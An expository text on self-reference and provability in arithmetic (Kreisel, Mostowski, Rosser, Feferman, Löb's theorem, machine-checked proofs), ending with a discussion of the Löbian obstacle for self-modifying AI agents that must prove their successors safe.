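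Henkin had asked in 1952 whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Kreisel replied in 1953 that this depends on the formula for provability. A simplified version of his example, due to Henkin, starts with a term t whose value is the code of the sentence

¬(t = t) ∧ Prov(t).

This sentence is refutable by logic alone. Now let K(x) be the formula ¬(x = t) ∧ Prov(x). K(x) excludes only the code of that sentence, so if PA is consistent, K(x) still holds of exactly the codes of the theorems of PA. But K(t) is the refutable sentence itself, so PA refutes a sentence that, by the criterion, states its own provability.

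Henkin and others objected to Kreisel's unusual formula for provability, K(x), while Halbach draws attention to the choice of term. The usual diagonal construction applied to K(x) gives a different term u, and PA proves K(u). In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* (2014), Halbach and Visser conclude that the behaviour of a supposedly self-referential sentence can depend on the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the method of constructing the sentence.

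Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, call sentences like K(t) accidental and look for conditions that exclude them. They also show that the criterion rules out little. The term t occurs three times in ¬(t = t) ∧ Prov(t). Replacing one, two or all three occurrences with x can give seven different formulas, and the sentence is an instance of each, so by the criterion it ascribes seven properties to itself.

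The incompleteness theorem does not depend on this dispute, since its proof uses only the equivalence G ↔ ¬□G. For the usual provability formula, PA proves that any two sentences satisfying this condition are equivalent. Grabmayr and colleagues don't think this justifies speaking of "the" Gödel sentence, because PA also proves that any two of its theorems are equivalent, so by the same standard it would have only one theorem.

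For other properties, the equivalence may not determine whether the sentence is provable. Suppose a formula Tr(x) defines truth for Σ1 sentences, so that PA proves φ ↔ Tr(⌜φ⌝) for every Σ1 sentence φ. The true sentence 0=0 and the false sentence 0=0′ both satisfy this equivalence, so it leaves open whether a sentence that states its own truth is provable. Halbach and Visser study such sentences in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic II* (2014). Halbach reports that for the most natural choice of Tr(x), and a code that gives longer expressions larger numbers, the usual construction produces a refutable sentence. But Vann McGee noticed that provability in a weaker theory, with induction only for Σ1 formulas, also defines truth for Σ1 sentences in PA. With that formula as Tr(x), the sentence is provable.

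The choice of code alone can determine whether a self-referential sentence is true. Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is even" gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own code is even. Every prime-power code is even, because the exponent of 2 is at least 1, so under that coding the sentence is true. If we write the sentence with only the symbols in the table above, it ends in a closing bracket, which has the number 7, so its four-bit code is odd and the sentence is false. Halbach thinks we should perhaps remain sceptical that arithmetic can fully represent self-reference, and treat phrases such as "states its own truth" as heuristic at best.

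Halbach also quotes a story by the philosopher John Perry about Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself, but however much he learns about Lingens, he does not know that he is Lingens. A program built with Kleene's theorem can calculate its number e and prove facts about program e. To apply these facts to its own output, it also needs instructions that treat program e as itself.

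## Testing whether a formula expresses provability

Suppose we change the proof checker so that it rejects every list ending in 0=S0. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, the original checker also rejects every such list, so the two checkers give the same answer for every pair of numbers and no amount of testing could tell them apart. But PA proves from the new checker's definition that it accepts no proof of 0=S0, and PA cannot prove this about the original checker.

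The logician Andrzej Mostowski gave an example of this kind. In the notation used here, his provability formula is

□ᴹφ = ∃y (Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝) ∧ ¬Prf(y, ⌜0=S0⌝)).

Like □φ, Mostowski's formula applied to φ is a Σ1 sentence, and if PA is consistent, it is true exactly when PA proves φ. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, cites Mostowski's formula as an exception to the second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory such as PA cannot prove its own consistency. A formula can therefore be true of exactly the Gödel numbers of PA's theorems and still not behave like provability within PA. To rule out such formulas, we need conditions on what PA proves about them.

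### The three derivability conditions

Let T be PA or any consistent extension of PA whose proofs a program can check. The derivability conditions for a provability formula □ are:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 means that whenever T proves a sentence φ, it also proves that φ is provable. D2 means that T proves that the provable sentences are closed under modus ponens. D3 means that T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

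In *A note on derivability conditions*, Kurahashi (2019) writes that Gödel only sketched the proof of the second incompleteness theorem in 1931 and never published the detailed version he had promised. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, using a somewhat different set of conditions. Martin Löb introduced D3 in 1955.

D1 is easy to prove for the standard formula, because □φ is a Σ1 sentence and T proves every true Σ1 sentence.

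For D2, suppose a codes a proof of φ → ψ, b codes a proof of φ, and c is the code of ψ. If we join the two proofs and add ψ as the last line, we get a proof of ψ with the code a ⌢ b ⌢ 2ᶜ. T has to prove that this works for every such a and b. The lines of the second proof and their premises all shift by len(a) places, so each line still follows by the same rule. T proves the necessary facts about joining sequences by induction.

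D3 is the condition that takes the most work to verify. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, describes this work as "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and refers the reader to George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* for the details.

### Proving Σ1-completeness inside the theory

D3 does not follow from D1, although it looks like D1 written as an implication. If a bounded search can check a sentence σ, then T proves either σ or ¬σ. In the first case T also proves □σ by D1, so in both cases T proves σ → □σ. This argument does not work for □φ, which T may be unable to prove or refute.

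For some sentences σ, the implication σ → □σ is not provable. One example is Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G → □G, it would prove that G implies both □G and ¬□G, so it would prove ¬G. But T cannot prove ¬G if it is sound for Σ1 sentences.

The implication is provable for every Σ1 sentence, however. This fact is called provable Σ1-completeness, and D3 is the special case in which σ is □φ. To prove it, we build up Σ1 formulas from simpler ones, which means working with formulas that have free variables. Write □φ(ẋ) for "the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into φ(x) is provable". For each Σ1 formula φ(x), the aim is to show that T proves

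∀x (φ(x) → □φ(ẋ)).

The argument starts with addition. T proves by induction on y that for all x and y, there is a proof that the numeral for x plus the numeral for y equals the numeral for x + y. If y is 0, the equation is an instance of the axiom x + 0 = x. If there is a proof for y, adding an instance of the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) and replacing equals by equals gives a proof for Sy. Multiplication works the same way, using the result for addition. We can avoid negation by rewriting "x is not equal to y" as "x is less than y or y is less than x".

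The remaining steps combine proofs. If two sentences have proofs, so does their conjunction, and a proof of either one gives a proof of their disjunction. A proof of φ(n) for some n gives a proof of ∃x φ(x). For "every i less than n", T uses induction on n, since a proof for the numbers below n and a proof for n give a proof for the numbers below n + 1.

Robinson arithmetic (Q) has no induction, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that Q cannot carry out the argument from consistency to the unprovability of G. The three conditions would suffice for this argument, so Q must fail at least one of them. But the conditions don't require full induction. Grabmayr points out that certain systems of bounded arithmetic, much weaker than PA, have provability formulas that satisfy all three.

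Kurahashi shortens the work by improving an argument by Wilfried Buchholz. He derives provable Σ1-completeness for any Σ1 provability formula that satisfies D1 and one further condition: if T proves ∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x)), then T proves ∀x (□φ(ẋ) → □ψ(ẋ)). The standard formula satisfies this condition because we can take one fixed proof of the general statement, specialise it to the numeral for x, and apply modus ponens.

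Mostowski's formula satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2. By D1, T proves □ᴹ(0=0), and by the definition of □ᴹ, it proves ¬□ᴹ(0=S0). If D2 also held, T would prove ¬□ᴹ(0=0 → 0=S0), which means that 0=0 → 0=S0 is unprovable. This is equivalent to the consistency of T, so T cannot prove it.

### Rosser's formula

Rosser's formula, written □ᴿφ here, means that some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, □ᴿφ is true exactly when T proves φ, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes, but T also proves ¬□ᴿ(0=S0). T has a proof of ¬0=S0, with some code n, so a proof of 0=S0 with a code greater than n does not satisfy the formula. That leaves the numbers 0, 1, …, n, and T proves that none of them codes a proof of 0=S0. The same argument works for any sentence that T refutes.

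We can learn almost nothing about whether T is consistent from ¬□ᴿ(0=S0). Suppose we add to PA an axiom that leads to a contradiction, but only through a derivation far longer than the short proof of ¬0=S0. The new theory is inconsistent, yet ¬□ᴿ(0=S0) is still true of it, and even Q can prove this by checking the numbers up to n, the Gödel number of that short proof.

Rosser's formula satisfies D1, but it cannot satisfy both D2 and D3, because the second incompleteness theorem would then apply to it. To see why D2 might fail, suppose the smallest proofs of φ and φ → ψ have the codes 10 and 20, and neither sentence has a smaller refutation. Suppose also that the smallest proof of ψ has the code 100, but a refutation of ψ has the code 50. Then Rosser's formula holds of φ and φ → ψ but not of ψ. This can only happen if T is inconsistent, but a proof in T cannot rule it out by assuming that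 T is consistent.

The proof relation used to build the formula determines which of the two conditions fails. Kurahashi reports that Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and separately Toshiyasu Arai, found Rosser formulas that satisfy D2. Arai found others that satisfy D3, and David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found some that satisfy neither. Kurahashi requires each underlying proof relation to agree with Gödel's on every ordinary number, and PA must prove that both relations make the same formulas provable. The relations can differ only on nonstandard numbers, so running the checkers on examples would not show which conditions hold.

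No Rosser formula satisfies σ → □ᴿσ for every Σ1 sentence σ. To prove this, Kurahashi takes a Σ1 sentence σ that is provably equivalent to "some number codes a proof of ¬σ, and no smaller number codes a proof of σ". If a proof of σ comes before any proof of ¬σ, then σ is false, so T proves □ᴿσ → ¬σ. Suppose T also proved σ → □ᴿσ. Then it would prove σ → ¬σ, and therefore ¬σ. Some number would code that proof, and since T is consistent, no number would code a proof of σ. So σ would be true, and since T proves every true Σ1 sentence, it would also prove σ, contradicting its consistency. This result still allows some Rosser formulas to satisfy D3, because D3 requires the implication only when σ has the form □ᴿφ.

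### Several ways to state consistency

We can state that T is consistent in at least three ways:

1. No formula is provable together with its negation.
2. The sentence 0=S0 is not provable.
3. Some formula is not provable.

PA proves the first two statements equivalent for the standard provability formula, but not for every formula. Rosser's □ᴿφ compares proofs of φ with proofs of ¬φ, while □ᴿ¬φ compares proofs of ¬φ with proofs of ¬¬φ. So T cannot prove the first statement for Rosser's formula just from the fact that a proof of φ and a proof of ¬φ cannot each be smaller than the other. Arai's versions avoid this problem by first putting formulas into a normal form that removes double negations, and PA then proves the first statement too.

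*Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) mentions a Rosser formula that satisfies D3 and Hilbert and Bernays's weaker version of D2, which says that if T proves φ → ψ, then T proves □φ → □ψ. Kurahashi shows that for any formula that satisfies D1 and these two conditions, there is a sentence φ such that T cannot prove that φ and ¬φ are not both provable. So for this Rosser formula, T easily proves the second consistency statement but not the first.

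Hilbert and Bernays's conditions ensure that T does not prove the first statement, but they allow T to prove the second. D1, D2 and D3 ensure that T does not prove the second. According to Kurahashi, neither set of conditions ensures that T does not prove the third, the version Gödel used in 1931.

### Feferman's description of the axioms

Mostowski and Rosser changed which proofs count. In 1960 Solomon Feferman left the rules for proofs alone and changed the formula that describes the axioms. For PA, his idea is to replace "x codes an axiom of PA" with

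π(x): x codes an axiom of PA, and no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA with codes up to x.

If PA is consistent, the second clause is always true, so π(x) holds of exactly the codes of PA's axioms. PA also proves π(n) for the code n of each axiom, because for each finite set of its axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. The axioms in such a set can be joined into one sentence A. PA proves that if logic alone refutes A, then ¬A. It proves this for each sentence separately, a property called reflexiveness. Since PA also proves A, it proves that logic alone does not refute A, which means that the axioms in A are consistent.

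Suppose, reasoning in PA, that a contradiction follows from sentences that satisfy π. The proof uses finitely many of these sentences. Let m be the largest of their codes. Since m satisfies π, no contradiction follows from the axioms with codes at most m. But every axiom used in the proof has a code at most m, so the proof cannot exist. PA therefore proves that the theory described by π is consistent.

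This does not contradict the second incompleteness theorem. PA proves π(n) for each axiom separately, but it does not prove that every axiom of PA satisfies π, because it could then prove its own consistency. The definition of π guarantees that the theory it describes is consistent, since if PA were inconsistent, π would describe only the axioms before the first one that produces a contradiction.

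The provability formula built from π satisfies D1 because PA proves π(n) for each axiom it needs. It satisfies D2 because two proofs can be joined regardless of which sentences count as axioms. It does not satisfy D3. "No contradiction follows" is a Π1 statement, so "there is a proof from axioms that satisfy π" is not a Σ1 sentence, and provable Σ1-completeness does not apply to it. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* notes that the consistency statements built from Gödel's and Feferman's descriptions of the same axioms are not equivalent.

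### Whether an odd numbering can do the same

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued that we can't go from "T does not prove this sentence" to "T cannot prove its consistency" without showing that T proves none of the sentences that can reasonably be said to express its consistency. Grabmayr lists three choices, identified by Albert Visser, that affect the consistency sentence: the proof system, the Gödel numbering, and the formula that describes the axioms. Feferman's example concerns the formula for the axioms, and Grabmayr examines the numbering.

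The earlier numbering gives even codes to the theorems of T and odd codes to all other expressions, so "x is even" can serve as the provability formula. It satisfies D1 because T can prove that any given even number is even. It satisfies D2 and D3 because T can decide every instance of evenness and the theorems are closed under modus ponens. But T also proves that the code of 0=S0 is odd, so it proves the corresponding consistency statement.

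Here all three derivability conditions hold, but the diagonal lemma fails. Suppose there were a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "the code of G is odd". If T proved G, the code of G would be even, and T would prove this too, so T would be inconsistent. So T does not prove G, which makes the code of G odd. But T proves that the code is odd, and therefore proves G, which is a contradiction. No such sentence exists, so the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem, which starts from one, does not work here.

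This cannot happen under an acceptable numbering. Grabmayr proves that if a formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3 under such a numbering, T does not prove the consistency statement built from it. His theorem applies to every consistent theory T whose theorems a program can list and that contains R, a theory even weaker than Q. The proof translates the formula into a standard numbering. A program can translate between any two acceptable numberings, so an arithmetical formula can represent the translation, and the translated formula still satisfies the three conditions.

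The result is limited because D2 makes a separate claim for each pair of sentences φ and ψ, whereas a stronger version makes one claim about all codes x and y. Grabmayr constructs an acceptable numbering under which the code of φ → 0=0 grows so fast as a function of the code of φ that T cannot prove that, for every formula φ, φ → 0=0 has a code. Under such a numbering, T can prove every particular case of some elementary facts about formulas but cannot prove the general statements. Grabmayr suggests that results about the stronger conditions may require a stricter definition of an acceptable numbering.

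Grabmayr's theorem also assumes that any formula expressing provability satisfies the three conditions. Detlefsen disputes this, and Grabmayr leaves the disagreement open. Grabmayr does not claim the converse, and some formulas that satisfy all three conditions clearly do not express provability. One is x = x, which Grabmayr mentions, and another is "x is the code of a sentence", from an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*. The second formula satisfies D1 because every theorem is a sentence, and it satisfies D2 and D3 because their conclusions are always true. The second incompleteness theorem applies to this formula, but it implies only that T does not prove that 0=S0 is not a sentence.

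### What machine-checked proofs required

Many authors shorten the definition of the provability formula by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis. Gödel and Świerczkowski define it in full, but Paulson points out that even they do not prove their definitions correct. A proof assistant requires a proof of every such claim. Natarajan Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and O'Connor and John Harrison later completed others. The second theorem also requires the derivability conditions. In 2014 Paulson described his Isabelle proof of that theorem as apparently the first to be machine-checked.

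Paulson used the theory of hereditarily finite sets. He also had to define the syntax of formulas, the rules of proof and the provability formula, each once in Isabelle's own logic and once as a formula of the set theory. He then proved in Isabelle that the set theory proves A exactly when it proves the formula expressing that A is provable. His incompleteness theorems cover the set theory with any one true sentence added as an axiom, while O'Connor's version of the first theorem also covers infinitely many additional axioms.

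Paulson gives the sizes of several parts:

| Part of the work | Length |
|---|---|
| Basic properties of "is a subset of", proved in the set theory | over 200 lines |
| Substitution has only one result, proved in the set theory | about 600 lines |
| Membership and subset claims needed for provable Σ1-completeness | under 450 lines |

*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* adds about 400 lines on relations, functions and finite sequences. The proofs did not get steadily longer as the results became more advanced, even for the derivability conditions. Paulson saved effort by relying on Σ1-completeness. To show that the set theory proves a true Σ1 sentence, he only had to prove the sentence in Isabelle's own logic, where automation is available. "Substitution has only one result" is not a Σ1 sentence, so he had to derive it step by step in the set theory.

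Paulson also avoided finding bounds for the searches by following Świerczkowski in using Σ1 formulas, though this required the 600-line proof about substitution. Boolos spends more than a page proving one such bound, for the coding of terms.

The work revealed problems in earlier accounts of provable Σ1-completeness. The argument puts a name for x into a formula, then a name for y, and so on. Boolos and Świerczkowski describe the result as a formula that keeps x and y as its free variables. Paulson found that this does not work, because x ranges over all sets, including the code of the variable y, so substituting for y later could change what was put in for x. He instead used a new variable x′, assumed to be the code of a name for x. A name contains no variables, so later substitutions leave it unchanged.

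Świerczkowski's proof also had a gap where it relied on an ordering of the sets. Paulson closed the gap without an ordering by proving together that if x is a member of y, this is provable, and that if x is a subset of y, this is provable. Each claim reduces to simpler cases of both. Two sets are equal if each is a subset of the other, so the same result for equality follows. Apart from the induction axioms of the set theory, the development needed only ordinary and complete induction on numbers.

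### Auditing a provability formula

Someone who has to decide whether a formula expresses provability in T can go through the following checks:

1. **Numbering.** A program can tell which numbers are codes, and every operation that builds formulas is computable on codes.
2. **Extension.** The formula holds of the code of every theorem and of nothing else. "x is the code of a sentence" fails here.
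3. **Axioms.** The formula for the axioms is Σ1 and tests only the form of a sentence. Feferman's fails because it also tests for consistency.
4. **Proofs.** Whether a list counts as a proof depends only on whether each line is an axiom or follows by a rule. Mostowski's formula also looks at which sentence the list proves, and Rosser's looks at other proofs.
5. **Derivability conditions.** There is a proof of D1, D2 and D3 for this formula in this theory, including a proof of Σ1-completeness inside the theory or a direct argument for D3.
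6. **Consistency statement.** Any claim that T does or does not prove its consistency specifies which sentence it means.

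## Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

### Henkin's question

The derivability conditions settle the question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952: is a sentence that states its own provability provable? The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H for which Peano arithmetic (PA) proves

H ↔ □H.

The consistency of PA was enough to show that Gödel's sentence G is unprovable and true, but no such argument works for H. H is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, and neither case leads to an obvious contradiction.

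Georg Kreisel's reply, that the answer depends on the formula for provability, left the standard formula undecided. In *The Henkin Sentence*, Halbach and Visser (2014) point out that in 1952 nobody had reason to expect one answer for all reasonable choices of code and formula. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, found one. An early version of his paper dealt only with H, and at the referee's suggestion he turned the argument into a general theorem:

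If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

As before, T is PA or an extension of PA whose proofs a program can check, and □ is a provability formula for T that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. T proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence above, so T proves H by Löb's theorem. Kreisel constructed a provability formula for which PA refutes the corresponding sentence. If PA is consistent, his formula must violate at least one of the three conditions.

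### The proof

Löb's paper ends with a paradox in ordinary language that makes the proof easier to follow. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." Suppose B is true. Then A is also true, by what B states. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument would prove any sentence, and it doesn't use the word "not".

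Löb's theorem replaces "true" with "provable". Suppose T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → P, gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". T then proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma
2. L → (□L → P), by logic from line 1
3. □(L → (□L → P)), by D1 from line 2
4. □L → □(□L → P), by D2 from line 3
5. □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P), by D2
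6. □L → (□□L → □P), by logic from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → □□L, by D3
8. □L → □P, by logic from lines 6 and 7
9. □P → P, by assumption
10. □L → P, by logic from lines 8 and 9
11. L, by logic from lines 1 and 10
12. □L, by D1 from line 11
13. P, by modus ponens from lines 10 and 12

The proof uses the assumption only at line 9. In the paradox, the corresponding step goes from "A is true" to A, which nobody would question. For provability, we have to assume the step from "A is provable" to A, and the theorem shows how strong this assumption is. Löb used five conditions. He took four from Hilbert and Bernays and derived the fifth, D3, from them.

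Once the sentence L has been constructed, arguments like this one use only D1, D2, D3 and the rules of propositional logic. Provability logic is a notation for such arguments, in which letters stand for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic and □ stands for provability. In this notation, Löb's theorem becomes □(□P → P) → □P, which T also proves.

### "Provable, therefore true"

Inside T, the sentences of the form □P → P together express the principle that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves such a sentence only if it proves P. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove the conjecture. If PA is consistent, it cannot even prove "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3".

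The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is 0=S0. Since T proves ¬(0=S0), □(0=S0) → 0=S0 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0=S0), which is the consistency statement Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0=S0, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

Conversely, we can derive Löb's theorem by applying the second incompleteness theorem to T + ¬P, the theory T with ¬P added as an axiom. Suppose T proves □P → P. Then T + ¬P proves that T does not prove P. T can also prove that T + ¬P is inconsistent exactly when T proves P. So T + ¬P proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Therefore T proves P.

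None of this gives us a reason to doubt PA. If T is sound, every sentence □P → P is true, even though T does not prove most of them. These missing proofs don't matter when we have inspected a proof of P, since that proof gives us P directly. We need the principle □P → P only for proofs that nobody has inspected yet.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory T. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows □A, but it cannot derive A from □A, so it has to ask for the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The machine can have the same trouble with its own reasoning, since there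 may be a short proof that A is provable even when every proof of A is astronomically long.

Weaver's easy remedy for both cases is to let the machine act on □A as well as on A. This works because the machine knows in advance which sentence its assistant has to prove, so a successor that will choose its own actions is a harder case.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study that case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Their research developed partly at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on agent foundations.

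A simple version of their problem goes as follows. Write Safe(a) for the sentence that action a does no harm. An agent takes an action a only if T proves Safe(a). It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. To approve this, the agent must prove in T that the successor will do no harm. Suppose the successor takes some action a. From the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor acts only on proofs, so □Safe(a) holds. It remains to get from □Safe(a) to Safe(a). Because the agent does not know which action the successor will take, it needs this step for all of them:

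for every action a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).

If T proved that every action it proves safe is safe, it would prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for each particular action a, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, Safe(a) for each action. The agent's rule would then exclude nothing, and T would be unsound if even one possible action is harmful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if the agent knows the successor's source code completely and has no doubt that the successor's proof checker works. It also arises without a successor, when the agent reasons about its own later self running the same program tomorrow.

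If the successor had only three possible actions, the agent could try to prove each one safe in advance, which would make the successor's own reasoning redundant. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, consider successors far more intelligent than the agent that builds them. They start from what they call the Vingean principle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises it as the claim that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor abstractly, for example from the fact that the successor acts only on proofs of safety. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they use proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

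### Weaker theories for later generations

An agent can use a stronger theory to justify trusting proofs in a weaker one. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P". An agent that uses T₁ can carry out the argument above for a successor that uses T₀, and approve it. T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and so on. All these theories are sound if PA is.

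In this scheme, an agent can trust only successors with weaker theories than its own. An agent with T₅ can build one with T₄, which can build one with T₃, and so on down to the agent with T₀, which can approve no successor of this kind. Giving a successor a stronger theory than its builder's does not help. T₁ proves everything that T₀ proves, so if T₀ could prove "if T₁ proves P, then P", it could also prove "if T₀ proves P, then P", and Löb's theorem would apply. A program that rewrites itself to improve would therefore have to accept a weaker theory with each rewrite, and its designers would have to decide at the start how many rewrites it may make.

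For many safety claims, PA's consistency is enough to justify trusting a proof in PA. Suppose "this program never does anything harmful" is a Π1 sentence. If it were false, PA would refute it, so PA could also prove it only if PA were inconsistent. PA proves the facts about Σ1 sentences used in this argument, so PA + Con(PA) proves every Π1 sentence that PA proves to be provable in PA. Relying on consistency shortens each step of the descent but does not eliminate the descent.

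Surprisingly, the descent does not have to end. Let ψ(n) state that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Using the diagonal lemma, we can define theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where Tₙ is PA with the single extra axiom

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁).

If set theory is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA proves each instance by checking finitely many numbers. Every Tₙ in the infinite sequence therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

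It is less obvious that these theories are consistent. To show that they are, we add to set theory the false assumption that set theory is inconsistent. Then ψ(k) fails for some first number k, so the extra axiom of Tₖ is true and Tₖ is sound. Tₖ₋₁ adds only the true statement that Tₖ is consistent, so it is sound too, and we can work back step by step to T₀. Set theory with the false assumption thus proves that T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, set theory could also prove that, by checking the proof of a contradiction. The false assumption would then lead to a contradiction, so set theory would prove its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if set theory is consistent, T₀ is too, and the same holds for every Tₙ. Their extra axioms are therefore true, and all the theories are sound if PA is.

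An agent could in principle create an endless line of successors this way. But each successor's theory would still be weaker than its predecessor's, and the agent's confidence in its successors would depend on an axiom about contradictions in set theory that has no connection with what the agents do.

### Parametric polymorphism

Another technique from the research on tiling agents, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. In one version, the language of PA gets a new name κ for some natural number, without any axiom that states which one. The theory T consists of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

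κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1),

where □ now refers to proofs in T itself. If T proves something about κ, we may conclude that it holds of κ − 1, provided κ is not 0.

If PA is true, then T is true whichever number κ names. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they apply only when κ > 0. If T is true when κ is 6, then everything T proves about κ is true of 6. When κ is 7, the new axioms require only that what T proves about κ is true of κ − 1, which is 6, so T is true for 7 as well. The same argument works from any number to the next.

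To see how this avoids the obstacle, let Safe(i, m) mean that nothing harmful happens in generation i or in the m generations after it. The agent of generation i takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that Safe(i, κ) will then hold, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose it considers building agent i + 1, which follows the same rule, and has checked that the building itself is harmless. It can then reason in T as follows. If κ is 0, only generation i matters, and it is harmless. If κ is greater than 0, agent i + 1 will act only if T proves that its action leads to Safe(i + 1, κ). By the new axiom, the action then leads to Safe(i + 1, κ − 1). Since generation i is also harmless, Safe(i, κ) holds, as the rule requires.

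A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the line of agents does not die out after κ generations, because agents of this kind never discover anything about κ, including whether it has been used up. In the version above, T is true for every value of κ, so it proves neither that κ is greater than any particular number nor that κ is at most that number. Agent number 1,000 is therefore in the same position as agent number 1.

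The technique limits what the agents can prove. We know that T is true for every value of κ, so a proof of Safe(i, κ) shows us that no harm will occur in any later generation, but the agents cannot draw this conclusion. If their rule required a proof that no harm will ever occur, they would need to get from "T proves this" to "this" without mentioning κ, and T allows that step only if κ > 0. T cannot prove κ > 0, and if we added it as an axiom, Löb's theorem would make the new theory inconsistent as soon as we let □ refer to it. The technique therefore suits an agent whose goal concerns some unspecified finite stretch of the future.

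The agents described so far also accept any action they can prove good enough. The same comment describes this as the easiest case, and agents that improve on a fallback plan as the next. An agent that looks for the best available action has to compare successors, and proving that one is safe does not establish which is best.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver changes the notion of trust. He first shows that two problems survive his easy remedy of letting a machine act on □A as well as on A. In the first, the machine has proved "A or □A". It ought to act, since either one permits the action, but it may be unable to prove either half. In the second, A has the form "every n has property B", and the machine has proved that for every n there is a proof that n has B, but it may be unable to conclude that every n has B.

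Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. Even if T proves that B(n) is provable in T for every n, it cannot always prove that every n has B. For example, let B(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0=S0 in T". T can prove that B(n) is provable for every n, because if n codes no such proof, a finite check establishes B(n), and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But a proof in T that every n has B would be a proof of T's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

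Nor can the machine simply ignore all the boxes when it decides what a theorem permits. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent:

□¬□(0=S0) → □(0=S0).

Erasing every box leaves "if 0 is not equal to S0, then 0=S0", which is false.

Weaver uses a predicate for assertibility instead of truth. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Write Wφ for "φ is assertible" (Weaver uses a box, which here stands for provability). His axioms include the scheme φ → Wφ, and W distributes over "and", "or" and "for every n". They do not include Wφ → φ, because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that rely on Wφ → φ. For sentences that contain W, Weaver also drops the law that every sentence is either true or false. Another axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible.

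A sentence that denies its own assertibility then leads to no contradiction. Let L be equivalent to ¬WL. If L holds, then WL follows by the first scheme and ¬WL follows by the equivalence, so we have proved ¬L. A contradiction would also require ¬WL, which we could derive from ¬L only with the missing principle WL → L.

The resulting theory proves a single sentence stating that all of its theorems are assertible. This handles both of the remaining problems. The machine derives WA from "A or □A", because each half implies WA. It also derives "for every n, B(n) is assertible" from "for every n, B(n) is provable", and then derives that "every n has B" is assertible. It can therefore act if we let WA count as permission whenever A does. Weaver also proves that this is safe in the sense that, if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the theory never proves WA, WWA or any longer string of this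 kind for a false arithmetical sentence A.

However, the machine never infers A from WA. All of Weaver's axioms would remain true if every sentence were assertible, so his theory cannot prove any sentence unassertible, not even 0=S0. The reassurance comes from a theorem about the theory, and that theorem assumes that the underlying arithmetic is sound. A designer who accepts this assumption can tell the machine to act on WA, but the machine cannot prove from its axioms that doing so leads to true conclusions.

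### Giving up arithmetic or introspection

The diagonal lemma lets us write an axiom stating the consistency of the theory that contains it. If we add such an axiom to PA, the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The logician Dan Willard found weaker theories that remain consistent with such an axiom. They describe addition and multiplication as relations between numbers, and they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Willard can add every Π1 theorem of PA, suitably reworded, and these theories still prove their own consistency for certain proof systems.

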